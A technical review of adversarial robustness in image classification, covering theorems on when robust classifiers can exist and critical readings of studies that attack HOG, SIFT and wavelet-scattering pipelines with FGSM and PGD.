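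Real high-resolution photographs contain more detail than small ones, so the data may also contribute. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the images of each class occupied a rapidly shrinking share of the possible images as resolution rose. This conflicts with the assumptions of most proofs that high dimension makes adversarial examples inevitable. They leave open whether the effect of image size comes mainly from the data's geometry or the networks' architecture.

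## Theorems on which distributions allow a robust classifier

Several theorems concern R*, the best robust accuracy that a distribution allows. They show that R* is near chance for some distributions and 100% for others. The results differ because the proofs make different assumptions about the data. Which results apply to photographs depends on which of those assumptions photographs meet.

### Concentration of measure

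If images are uniformly distributed over the cube of all images with n pixel values between 0 and 1, their standard deviation along any direction is 0.29, however large n is. A flat boundary that cuts the cube in half is therefore within an ℓ2 distance of 1 from nearly every image. By comparison, with CIFAR-10's n of 3,072, two random images from the cube are about 23 apart, and opposite corners are about 55 apart.

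Curved boundaries do not help much. Any set that holds half the volume has almost everything else close to it, a property called concentration of measure. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use it in the following form. Let Φ be the cumulative normal distribution, and let a set A fill a share Φ(α) of the cube. Then the set $A_\varepsilon$ of all points within an ℓ2 distance ε of A satisfies

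$$\mathrm{Vol}(A_\varepsilon)\ \ge\ \Phi\big(\alpha+\sqrt{2\pi}\,\varepsilon\big)$$

If a set fills half the cube, α is 0. The points within a distance of 0.5 from the set then fill at least 89% of the cube, and those within a distance of 1 fill at least 99.4%.

If ten equally likely classes share the cube and a classifier gives each label a tenth of it, the region outside any one label fills 90% of the cube, so α is 1.28. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, that region expands to at least Φ(1.28 + 1.25), or 99.44%, of the cube. This leaves at most 0.56% of the cube where the classifier assigns that label and an attacker cannot change it. The total for all ten labels is at most 5.6%, so at least 94% of points are either misclassified or open to attack.

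A classifier can do better with unequal regions. For example, one that always answers "cat" is right on 10% of points under any attack. Applying the inequality to regions of every size shows that R* is at most about 20%, and a classifier would have to use only two of the ten labels to reach that bound.

Another argument, explained by Xiong and colleagues, starts from the set of inputs a classifier already gets wrong. Concentration limits how far most other points can be from that set. On the uniform cube, a 1% error rate grows to at least 14% at a perturbation budget of 0.5 and at least 57% at a budget of 1.

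The bound is much weaker for ℓ∞ attacks. At 8/255, the 94% falls to 13%. Shafahi and colleagues point out that some sets do expand that slowly, so the weaker bound is not a flaw in the proof. For example, if the label depends on one pixel value, being able to change all the others doesn't help the attacker.

### Bounded densities

Shafahi and colleagues extend the result to classes that do not fill the cube evenly. Let $U_c$ be the highest value of class c's probability density, which would be 1 if the class were spread evenly over the whole cube. If the classifier gives label c to a share $f_c$ of the cube, and $f_c$ is at most half, then a random image of the class is misclassified or open to attack with a probability of at least

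$$1-U_c\Big[1-\Phi\big(\alpha_c+\sqrt{2\pi}\,\varepsilon\big)\Big],\qquad \alpha_c=\Phi^{-1}(1-f_c)$$

A class spread evenly over a tenth of the cube has $U_c = 10$, which again gives 94%. The limit holds for every classifier that meets the condition on $f_c$, however it was trained.

Photographs are far from meeting the assumption that $U_c$ is modest. In the ten-class example, the bound reaches zero when $U_c$ is 178. A class would exceed that density if each of the 3,072 pixel values in its images were confined to 99.8% of the range from 0 to 1. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph have similar values, which confines photographs far more tightly than that.

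Copying pixels leaves R* unchanged under ℓ2 attacks as well as ℓ∞ ones, provided that the ℓ2 budget grows in proportion to the image's width. Shafahi and colleagues prove this for MNIST digits. When a b by b block of copies replaces each pixel, a budget of bε limits the best classifier exactly as much as ε does on the original digits. Adversarially trained networks followed this rule, withstanding about twice the perturbation on digits twice as wide. Networks with standard training became far more vulnerable on the larger digits, and this increase must therefore be due to their training.

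Shafahi and colleagues then compared CIFAR-10 with digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, which have almost the same number of values per image. CIFAR-10 was much more vulnerable under both kinds of training. They attribute this partly to CIFAR-10's more varied images, whose density should have a lower peak. That is plausible, but they did not estimate the density of either dataset.

### Data from a smooth generator

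Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, replace the cube with a generator g, like the networks that synthesise pictures. It draws d random numbers z from a standard normal distribution and turns them into an image g(z). The main assumption is that g is smooth, so that a small change in z makes only a small change in the image. In the simplest case, the image never changes by more than L times the change in z. If no label covers more than half of the images, then the share of images whose label some perturbation of size η or less can change is at least

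$$1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}$$

A perturbation of 2L is enough for 83% of images. Suppose the images are scaled to have the same average norm as z, which is about √d. With L = 1, the perturbation is 20% of the average image norm when d is 100, and 2% when d is 10,000.

This limit also applies to every classifier, including a perfect one. The perturbed image is an output of the generator, so it may really belong to the other class. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people are robust to small perturbations, natural images can't come from a generator that is both smooth and high-dimensional.

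The same argument implies that adversarial perturbations transfer between classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of images, the guaranteed share of images on which a single perturbation fools both is at most 2δ lower than the share for one classifier. For example, two classifiers that disagree on 5% of images share an adversarial perturbation of size 2L on at least 73% of images. This explains transfer without assuming similar architectures or training, but only for perturbations large enough for the bound to apply.

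Using a CIFAR-10 generator with latent dimension d = 100, Fawzi and colleagues calculated that a perturbation of at most 10% of the image's norm must be able to change the label of a quarter of images. In practice, perturbations of 0.2% were enough to change the labels given by an adversarially trained network, and 0.02% was enough for a network with standard training. The theorem's upper bound is about 50 times higher than the robustness of the better network, so it leaves most of that network's vulnerability unexplained. The calculation also applies to the generator's images. For real photographs, the bound on average robustness has an extra term for the distance between the real and generated distributions.

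### Distance between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, assume the opposite, that images of different classes are always at least 2r apart. Under this assumption, they construct a robust classifier. It measures the distance from an image to each class (the set of all images that class could contain) and picks the nearest. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others. An attack of size r changes each distance by at most r, so no other class can become nearer than the right one.

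They measured ℓ∞ distances in four datasets, after setting aside a few duplicated or very noisy images:

| Dataset | Closest test and training images of different classes | Closest training images of different classes | Usual budget | Closest training distance as a multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 | 36 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
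| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 | 3.0 |

In CIFAR-10, any two training images of different classes differ by at least 54 of the 255 steps in some pixel value. This is more than twice the attack budget of 8/255, so perturbing both images can close the gap by at most 16 steps.

These distances are between samples, but the theorem needs distances between all possible images. In high dimensions, samples can be far apart even when the classes are not well separated. For example, among 50,000 points drawn uniformly from the 3,072-dimensional cube, the closest two are typically about 21 apart in ℓ2. These points would pass the test at a budget of 10, yet no classifier for the ten classes on that cube can keep more than about 20% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5.

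Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee robustness on the whole distribution. They expect close pairs of images with different labels to be rare, since they found none between the test and training sets. The measurements are evidence against one simple explanation of low robust accuracy, that CIFAR-10 contains many nearly identical images with different labels.

### Classes in small volumes

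Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, ask what a distribution must look like for a robust classifier to exist. They scale the images to fit in a ball of radius 1. If some classifier has a robust error of at most δ at an ℓ2 budget of ε, then at least one class must have a share 1 − δ of its images in a set S with

$$\mathrm{Vol}(S)\ \le\ C\,e^{-n\varepsilon}$$

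where C is the volume of the region to which the classifier gives that label. The reason is that a safe image must lie at least ε inside its region, and trimming a high-dimensional region by ε on all sides removes nearly all of its volume. With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.01, less than one part in 10¹³ remains.

Small volume is necessary but not sufficient for a robust classifier, because all the classes could share the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated. Each class k must have a set $S_k$ that holds at least 1 − δ of its images, and at most a fraction γ of its images may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Some classifier then has a robust error of at most δ + γ.

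In one of their examples, they pack one class around a single point on a sphere, with a density that rises without limit towards it, and spread the other class evenly over the rest of the sphere. Shafahi and colleagues have a similar impossibility theorem for the sphere, but the unlimited density makes its bound vacuous. Concentration of measure helps the defender in this example, because in high dimensions nearly all of the evenly spread class lies about a quarter of the way around the sphere from the point at the centre of the first class.

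Pal and colleagues argue that since people classify photographs robustly, photographs must be concentrated in small volumes. That relies on human robustness to worst-case changes, which nobody has measured. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volumes directly. For each class, they drew the smallest box around its images, with sides along the directions in which the images vary most independently (the principal components), and calculated

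$$\lambda_c=-\frac{\ln \mathrm{Vol}(\mathrm{Box}_c)}{n}$$

A class in a box of volume $e^{-n\lambda_c}$ meets the small-volume condition for any ε up to $\lambda_c$. The three datasets were images of vegetable seeds, images of food, and pictures from ten image generators, labeled by generator. At 32 by 32 pixels, the average $\lambda_c$ was 0.80 for seeds, 0.82 for food and 1.28 for generated pictures. At 96 by 96, it was 2.91 for seeds, 2.27 for food and 2.70 for generated pictures. Even the lowest of these averages corresponds to a box that fills about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ of the cube.

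At that density, the cube theorem gives no information about any realistic attack. Its bound rises above zero only if the mean squared change per pixel value exceeds about 0.25, which is more than the average difference between two completely random images. Typical attacks in the study needed a mean squared change between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴.

The estimates are rough. A box has no volume unless it contains more images than each image has pixel values, so the researchers made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering a few hundred originals. New photographs could fall outside the box. The conclusion about the cube theorem probably still holds because the margin is so large. However, the study did not measure whether the classes are far enough apart to guarantee a robust classifier.

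Their finding that larger images are easier to attack also depends on measuring attacks by the mean squared change per pixel value. On food photographs, the mean squared change needed to fool an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 90% of the images it had classified correctly fell from 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ at 64 pixels wide to 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ at 400. As a total ℓ2 distance, the change rose from about 2.0 to 5.2. Under the rule for copied pixels, it could have risen to about 12 if the problem had been equally hard at both sizes. The larger images were therefore more vulnerable relative to their size, although the attack needed a larger total change.

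Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also extend the cube theorem to attacks that aim for a particular wrong label. They prove that the extra distortion these attacks need becomes negligible as n grows, if the density is bounded and every label covers a minimum share of the cube. On the food photographs, targeted attacks needed 3.6 times the mean squared change of ordinary attacks when images were 64 pixels wide, and 2.6 times when they were 400 pixels wide. This trend agrees with the theorem, but photographs violate its density assumption too.

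### The number of images needed

Even where a robust classifier exists, a learner may need too many images to find it. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, prove this for a simple distribution. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the image is

$$x = y\,\theta^{*}+\sigma z$$

where z is standard normal noise and θ* is a fixed vector of length √d, with d the number of values in an image. The noise level σ is at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$.

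One labelled image (x, y) is enough to learn an accurate classifier, which labels a new image by the sign of its inner product with w = yx. The θ* part of w contributes about d to this product. The random noise adds up to a constant multiple of d, with a constant small enough to keep the error below 1%.

As in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, however, an ℓ∞ attacker can shift the score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of w. With a single image and σ near its limit, noise dominates w, and the shift is of order $\varepsilon d^{5/4}$. This exceeds d unless ε is below about $d^{-1/4}$. Averaging yx over m images divides the noise in w by √m. The attack then fails once $\varepsilon d^{5/4}/\sqrt{m}$ falls below d, which gives

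$$m \approx \varepsilon^{2}\sqrt d$$

Schmidt and colleagues prove that this many images are enough, up to a constant, for ε up to 1/4. They also prove that no learning algorithm can succeed with far fewer. Any algorithm given fewer than a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ images has essentially the same robust error as guessing. Sixteen times as many pixel values would therefore require about four times as many images for the same ε, although one image would still be enough for accuracy without perturbations.

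This theorem limits what a learner can achieve from finite data. It doesn't limit R*, because a classifier that knew θ* would be robust in this example.

The result also depends on the distribution. In a companion example, every value is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class pattern slightly more than half the time. One training image is again enough for accuracy, and a linear classifier needs roughly $\varepsilon^2 d$ images to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 undoes the attack and needs only one image. This is consistent with the guaranteed robustness that Ding and colleagues obtained on black-and-white digits.

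Prach and Lampert (2024) construct a more extreme case in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. In each input, every value but the last is a random sign, and a fixed but arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination of signs. The last value is tiny and reveals the label. A classifier that reads this value has 100% clean accuracy, and one that applied the rule would have 100% robust accuracy. But an attacker can erase the tiny value, and a learner can't infer the rule for combinations it has not seen. For a training set the size of CIFAR-10's, 23 values are enough to keep every learner's robust accuracy below 51% on average over the possible rules.

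They also prove that if some classifier withstands ℓ∞ attacks of size δ, then with enough training data, giving each image the label of its nearest training image achieves 99% robust accuracy at δ/2. For CIFAR-10 at δ = 8/255, the proof requires 37 × 32³⁰⁷² training images, so the existence of a robust classifier doesn't establish whether anyone could learn it.

Photographs do not follow either construction exactly, but CIFAR-10 shares their important property of having low-variance directions that predict the label. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 principal components along which the images vary most. This left about 2% of the variance, but a standard network still reached about 85% clean accuracy. After they restored the 16 strongest components, a standard network reached 86%, but a network built to guarantee robustness reached only 35% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.14. With complete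 images, one of their robust networks reached 61.7%.

Each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set also raised guaranteed robust accuracy by about 5 percentage points. The robust networks could fit the training images almost perfectly under attack, so a lack of capacity did not explain their errors on new images.

### The regions that networks learn

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look at the trained network instead of the data. They define its perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs to which it gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample the set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident enough. They then measure how many directions the samples vary in, using the participation ratio

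$$d_{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along principal component j. The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction, and equals the number of pixel values if it is the same in every direction.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for the photographs in a class. For a standard ImageNet network, it was more than 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20. A second estimate of dimension, based on the distances between each sample and its two nearest neighbours, was at least 500 for the CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for photographs. Volume grows exponentially with dimension, so the paper calls the mismatch exponential misalignment. It proposes this mismatch as the cause of adversarial examples, because if the "cat" region spreads in nearly every direction, every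 image is close to it.

Salvatore and colleagues tested the idea on 18 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. More robust networks had lower participation ratios, down to about 250, and their regions were further from random noise. In the most robust networks, a few of the classes with the lowest ratios produced recognisable images of horses, dogs and deer from noise.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sampling method partly produces it. If a small change to random noise is enough to make a network confident, the resulting samples are still mostly noise and vary in almost every direction. A robust network requires larger changes, which leave less of the original noise. The participation ratio may therefore be less a cause of vulnerability than another measure of it.

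The comparison with people has a similar problem. Salvatore and colleagues compare everything a network accepts as a cat with photographs of cats, but people would also accept those photographs with all kinds of faint noise added. To show that the dimension of these regions causes vulnerability, an experiment would have to reduce that dimension directly and then attack the network.

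## Edge histograms attacked through a neural network

Most of the experiments so far compared networks with each other, and networks may share weaknesses because they learn in similar ways. A classifier built on hand-crafted features learns only how to turn those features into a label. If a perturbation computed on a network also misleads such a classifier, it probably changes something in the image that both models use.

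The histogram of oriented gradients, or HOG, is a popular set of hand-crafted features. It records how strongly brightness changes in each direction within each small region of an image.

### From pixels to histograms

As scikit-image's *Histogram of Oriented Gradients*, a page of documentation for an image-processing library, explains, the calculation starts with the gradient at every pixel. For a grey image I, with rows r and columns c, this consists of two differences between neighbouring pixels:

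$$g_x=I(r,c+1)-I(r,c-1),\qquad g_y=I(r+1,c)-I(r-1,c)$$

The gradient's length, $\sqrt{g_x^2+g_y^2}$, gives the strength of the edge. The gradient's direction is an angle between 0° and 180°, so a change from dark to light counts the same as one from light to dark.

The next step divides the image into square cells, often 8 by 8 pixels, and the range of angles into bins. With six bins, each covers 30°. Each pixel in a cell adds the length of its gradient to the bin that contains the gradient's direction, which gives six numbers per cell. If that direction is close to the boundary between two bins, a slight change in the image can move the pixel's contribution from one bin to the other. Course notes from Duke University describe splitting each contribution between the two nearest bins as a remedy. With nine bins, a gradient at 77° adds 65% of its length to the bin centred on 70° and 35% to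 the one centred on 90°. The scikit-image code, a copy of which is on GitVerse, instead puts the whole length into one bin.

Finally, HOG groups neighbouring cells into blocks and divides all the numbers in a block by their combined size, usually the square root of the sum of their squares. This makes the features less sensitive to lighting and contrast. Blocks overlap, so a cell can appear several times with different scaling. A 64 by 64 pixel image with cells of 8 by 8 pixels and six bins gives 384 numbers with one cell per block, or 1,944 with blocks of 3 by 3 cells.

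Binning is a form of rounding, which can undo a small perturbation, as it does on black-and-white digits. A gradient can turn by several degrees and stay in the same bin. Adding up the 64 pixels of a cell should also cancel many unrelated changes.

### One cell under attack

A very small cell shows where this protection fails. The four middle pixels below form a 2 by 2 cell in a smooth part of an image, where brightness rises by 3 steps per pixel to the right and 1 step per pixel downwards. On the right is the same patch after an attack that changes no value by more than 4 of the 255 steps:

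$$\begin{pmatrix}100&103&106&109\\101&104&107&110\\102&105&108&111\\103&106&109&112\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}100&99&110&109\\103&108&103&108\\104&109&104&109\\103&102&113&112\end{pmatrix}$$

Before the attack, each of the four pixels has $g_x=6$ and $g_y=2$, a gradient of length 6.3 at 18°. Together they add 25.3 to the bin for 0° to 30°. After the attack, $g_x$ is 0 at all four pixels and $g_y$ is either 10 or −6. All four gradients therefore have an orientation of 90° and add 32 to the bin that starts there, leaving the first bin empty. If the cell is its own block, normalisation turns both 25.3 and 32 into 1. The features change from (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0), as if a vertical edge had become a horizontal one.

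The same attack has almost no effect on a strong edge. Suppose brightness rises by 30 steps per pixel to the right and 8 downwards, so that each gradient has a length of 62 and points at 15°. After the attack, the four gradients point between 8° and 24°, in the same bin as before. Their total length falls from 248 to 227, but normalisation removes that difference too. Binning therefore protects strong edges but not faint ones, because a budget of 4/255 is enough to turn a gradient in any direction if both differences at its pixel are smaller than 8 steps.

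Larger blocks should help, because faint cells are then scaled together with stronger neighbours. If the two cells in this example form one block, the faint cell contributes only 0.10 to the first bin before the attack and 0.14 to the fourth bin after it, while the strong cell's entry stays close to 1.

### Perturbations from VGG16

Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, tested whether HOG filters out perturbations computed on a network. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64 by 64 pixels and attacked VGG16, a convolutional network, with FGSM and with ten steps of PGD. They then converted the attacked images to HOG features and gave them to five classifiers that had trained on features of unaltered images:

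- K-nearest neighbours finds the three training images with the most similar features and takes the majority label.
- A decision tree applies a series of thresholds to single features.
- A linear support vector machine, or SVM, separates the classes with flat boundaries.
- A kernel SVM can use curved boundaries.
- A small neural network has two hidden layers.

They used eight settings. The first seven varied the cell size, number of bins and block size at a budget of 4/255, and the eighth repeated the first at 8/255.

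At 4/255, FGSM reduced accuracy by between 16.6% and 59.1% relative to accuracy on unaltered images. Hsain and colleagues also tested AlexNet, an older convolutional network, on the attacked images, and its accuracy fell from 90% to 77%, a relative drop of 14.4%. They conclude that HOG offers no inherent protection and that adversarial vulnerability is a fundamental property of image classification systems.

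Larger blocks reduced the damage for every classifier except the decision tree. The table shows accuracy before and after FGSM at 4/255, with the relative drop in brackets:

| Classifier | One cell per block | Blocks of 3 by 3 cells |
|---|---|---|
| K-nearest neighbours | 54.3% → 30.4% (44%) | 71.6% → 59.7% (17%) |
| Decision tree | 35.2% → 20.8% (41%) | 41.2% → 20.2% (51%) |
| Linear SVM | 42.0% → 27.4% (35%) | 49.7% → 36.1% (27%) |
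| Kernel SVM | 74.3% → 31.0% (58%) | 86.2% → 59.8% (31%) |
| Small network | 48.5% → 28.0% (42%) | 64.8% → 45.2% (30%) |

Hsain and colleagues suggest that larger blocks average out high-frequency perturbations. The small cell above points to a simpler reason: one-cell blocks magnify faint gradients to the same size as strong ones. The decision tree may be an exception because it compares single features with thresholds, so a small shift in one feature can send an image down the wrong branch.

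### Accuracy on images the classifiers had already seen

All of these accuracies are for the images that the classifiers trained on. Hsain and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter because they wanted to measure the drop and not how well the classifiers generalise. But a classifier that has memorised its training images has more accuracy to lose. They also ran cross-validation, which tests a classifier on images left out of its training, for the four classical classifiers in the first setting. This allows a comparison:

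| Classifier | New images, unaltered | Training images, unaltered | FGSM, 4/255 | PGD, 4/255 | FGSM, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-nearest neighbours | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% | 37.0% | 13.9% |
| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% | 23.4% | 14.9% |
| Linear SVM | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% | 32.5% | 17.7% |
| Kernel SVM | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% | 43.2% | 13.2% |

The kernel SVM's 58% drop under the attack at 4/255 only brought its accuracy down to about its level on new, unaltered photographs. Any disturbance that made the training images unfamiliar could have done this. The problem is clearest for k-nearest neighbours. An unaltered training image is its own nearest neighbour, so only one of the other two needs to share its label for the image to be classified correctly. Even under FGSM at 4/255, this classifier was more accurate on the attacked training images than on new, unaltered ones.

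Memorisation may also explain part of the benefit of larger blocks. With 1,944 numbers per image instead of 384, an attacked image might stay closer to its own stored copy. Cross-validation with the larger blocks would help test this, but Hsain and colleagues ran it only in the first setting.

The linear SVM gives better evidence because it is about equally accurate on new and old images. It still lost 35% of its accuracy at 4/255, more than twice AlexNet's relative drop. At 8/255, all four classifiers fell far below their accuracy on new images. The loss of memorised matches can't explain this, so the perturbations seem to damage the HOG features that help recognise objects.

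It is less clear that they do so because VGG16 and HOG use the same features. Random changes of the same size would also scramble faint gradients, and Hsain and colleagues did not report testing this. They also reported only accuracy, not which wrong labels the classifiers gave. If a perturbation made both VGG16 and a HOG classifier mistake a dog for a frog, that would be much stronger evidence of a shared feature than two different mistakes.

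Enlarging the images probably also made HOG easier to disturb. Interpolation roughly halves the difference between neighbouring pixels, but the attacker could still change each pixel of the enlarged image by the full budget, so more of the gradients were weak enough for the attacker to change their direction.

Hsain and colleagues acknowledge that they used one dataset and one source network and did not repeat their runs. The small network's accuracy on unaltered images was 48.5% in the first setting and 42.0% in the eighth, although the two settings differ only in the attack. This 6.5-point gap must come from variation between training runs, and it is larger than many of the differences between HOG settings.

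### What a direct attack would add

None of these attacks used any knowledge of HOG, so the accuracies are upper limits on the classifiers' robust accuracy. Robust accuracy can be much lower, since PGD reduced VGG16 from 98% to about 1%, while AlexNet kept about 83% on the same images. Comparing the HOG classifiers with AlexNet shows how well VGG16's perturbations transfer to each, but not which is more robust.

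A white-box attack on HOG should be feasible. While a gradient stays within a bin, its contribution changes smoothly with the pixel values, so an attacker can calculate which pixel changes would lower an SVM's score for the right class. Splitting contributions between bins would also remove the jumps at the boundaries. Hsain and colleagues review earlier work in which direct attacks on HOG-based classifiers for orthopaedic disease did substantial damage.

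Hsain and colleagues are probably right that HOG is not a reliable defence, because a stronger attack could only lower the accuracies further. Their results don't support their broader claim that vulnerability is a fundamental property of image classification. The classifier that Ding and colleagues trained on black-and-white digits, with a guaranteed robust error of at most 3%, is a counterexample.

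### Why FGSM transferred better than PGD

FGSM did more damage than PGD in all 40 combinations of classifier and setting. Hsain and colleagues call this a reversal of the usual order and suggest that PGD exploits high-level features of VGG16 that are lost in the conversion to HOG.

But AlexNet was also less accurate under FGSM (77%) than under PGD (83%), so the pattern is not specific to HOG. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had already found that attacks with several steps transfer somewhat less well between networks than attacks with one. PGD may fit its perturbation too closely to the source network, but the size of the perturbation may also matter. FGSM moves nearly every value by the full budget, while PGD can leave many values short of it. FGSM would therefore usually disturb the image gradients more, even if the direction of the changes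 made no difference to HOG.

### A similarity score that does not fit the budget

Hsain and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each original image and its attacked version to show that the perturbations were hard to see. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two images' lists of pixel values. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, they report averages of 0.831 for FGSM and 0.832 for PGD, which are too low for that budget.

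Let an image x have n values between 0 and 1, with a root mean square of m. A perturbation δ within the budget has an ℓ2 size of at most ε√n, while the image has a size of m√n. The angle is therefore limited by

$$\sin\theta\ \le\ \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\|x\|_2}\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt n}{m\sqrt n}=\frac{\varepsilon}{m}$$

For an image of ordinary brightness, with m = 0.5, sin θ is at most 0.063 and the cosine similarity is at least 0.998. A similarity of 0.831 requires sin θ to be 0.556, which is possible only if the image is almost black, with m below 0.057, or the perturbation is about nine times the stated budget.

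The mistake may be harmless. The researchers could, for instance, have compared HOG features instead of pixels. But if the saved images contained larger changes, the steep falls in accuracy at 8/255 would be weak evidence about small perturbations. AlexNet's 77% makes an error of that size unlikely in the images it received, but those were presumably attacked at 4/255.

### HOG and SIFT as part of a defence

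Other researchers report that hand-crafted features make classifiers more robust. Siddique, Browne and Grimshaw (2026), in *Lateralized Learning for Multi-Class Visual Classification Tasks*, built a system loosely modelled on how the two halves of the brain divide work. It classifies photographs of 200 bird species using both the whole image and separate parts such as the beak, wing and tail.

Deep networks based on ResNet-50 make the initial predictions. If the whole-image network and the combined part networks agree, the system returns their answer. Otherwise, it crops the parts and computes HOG features and SIFT features, which also describe edge directions, but around selected points. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, use these features to make a third prediction of the species. The system returns the answer that two of the three predictions share, or adds their scores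 if all three differ.

Siddique and colleagues compared its accuracy with that of four ordinary networks:

| System | Unaltered | Iterative attack, medium | Iterative attack, strong | FGSM, 50/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lateralised system | 76.4% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 41.3% |
| VGG | 50.2% | 42.0% | 31.1% | 15.8% |
| SqueezeNet | 54.8% | 37.1% | 28.6% | 19.4% |
| AlexNet | 35.4% | 29.0% | 24.7% | 15.9% |
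| ResNet | 57.4% | 13.1% | 5.0% | 15.1% |

The lateralised system had the highest accuracy in every column, but it also started well ahead, perhaps because it had labels for the birds' parts during training. Under the medium iterative attack, it lost 20% of its original accuracy, compared with 16% for VGG and 18% for AlexNet. Under FGSM, it lost 46%, less than VGG (69%) or AlexNet (55%). At an FGSM budget of 150/255, its accuracy was only 4.4%.

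The attacks did not take the hand-crafted features into account. Siddique and colleagues computed all of them on a ResNet-50, which is why the ResNet row is so low under the iterative attacks. The random forests faced only transferred perturbations, as the HOG classifiers did in Hsain and colleagues' study. Siddique and colleagues also had no version of the system without HOG and SIFT, so the results can't show how much these features contributed. They attribute the robustness to the lateralised architecture.

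*SIFT-Graph* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used SIFT more directly. SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, finds distinctive points in an image, such as corners, and records the position, scale and main direction of each. It then divides a 16 by 16 patch around each point into 16 cells and makes a histogram of eight gradient directions in each cell, which gives 128 numbers per point. *SIFT-Graph* linked each point to its five nearest neighbours and fed the resulting graph to a neural network. A final classifier combined this network's output with that of a ResNet-50 or a vision transformer (ViT).

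On CIFAR-10, the addition improved accuracy under PGD at every budget they tried, including these:

| ℓ∞ budget | ViT | ViT with SIFT | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with SIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 96.8% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| 0.0010 (0.3/255) | 48.4% | 60.6% | 17.1% | 40.2% |
| 0.0056 (1.4/255) | 4.1% | 41.1% | 1.3% | 9.8% |
| 0.0100 (2.6/255) | 0.8% | 24.6% | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| 0.0316 (8/255) | 0.0% | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

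The gains were less consistent on CIFAR-100, where the ViT with SIFT did worse than the plain ViT at the two smallest budgets. He and colleagues fine-tuned the combined models further but used existing networks as the baselines, so some of the gain may come from the extra fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a plain ViT in the same way would show how much of the gain comes from SIFT.

He and colleagues describe their attack as white-box, but they do not explain how it handled SIFT. Ordinary SIFT software does not provide the gradients PGD needs to trace its points and histograms back to the pixels, and a point can appear or vanish abruptly as the image changes. If PGD received gradients only through the ResNet or ViT, it treated the SIFT features as constant and did not optimize the perturbation to change them. Wavelet scattering, another fixed transform, is easier to test because its gradients can be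 computed directly.

He and colleagues did not use an attack designed for SIFT-Graph, such as one that replaces SIFT with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, or Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that needs no gradients. Their evidence that SIFT is stable includes a picture of how its points respond to random noise, which is a much weaker test than a perturbation chosen to move them. Even under the PGD attack they used, the ViT with SIFT kept only 2.8% accuracy at 8/255, far less than the best adversarially trained networks keep under AutoAttack.

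## Fixed wavelet filters in front of a learned classifier

Wavelet scattering, like HOG, is a fixed image descriptor. Gradients can pass through each of its steps, so researchers can put it in front of a learned network and attack the combined system with PGD.

### Filter, take magnitudes, average, repeat

*Group Invariant Scattering* (Mallat, 2011) developed the theory of the scattering transform, and *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (Bruna and Mallat, 2012) applied it to images. A wavelet is a small patch of light and dark stripes that fades towards its edges. It responds only to stripes of a certain width and direction in one place, whereas a Fourier wave covers the whole image.

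The transform slides a wavelet ψ across the image x. Each wavelet is really a pair, with one member's stripes shifted by a quarter of a cycle. If the pair gives the values a and b at some point, the magnitude there is $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. This records how strong the stripes are but not exactly where they fall. Averaging the magnitudes over a window about $2^J$ pixels wide, with a smoothing filter φ, gives the first-order features:

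$$|x\star\psi_{1}|\star\phi$$

Here ⋆ means sliding a filter across an image. These features are similar to SIFT's histograms of edge directions. The averaging loses detail within each window, so the transform also applies a second wavelet to the magnitudes before averaging:

$$\big||x\star\psi_{1}|\star\psi_{2}\big|\star\phi$$

The second-order features describe how the stripes are arranged, which helps to tell a corner from a plain edge.

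None of the filters depends on training data. With J = 2 and eight directions, they turn each colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image into 81 small maps: one of average brightness, 16 of first order and 64 of second order. Each map has 8 by 8 values, so the whole image becomes 15,552 numbers, about five times the original number of pixel values.

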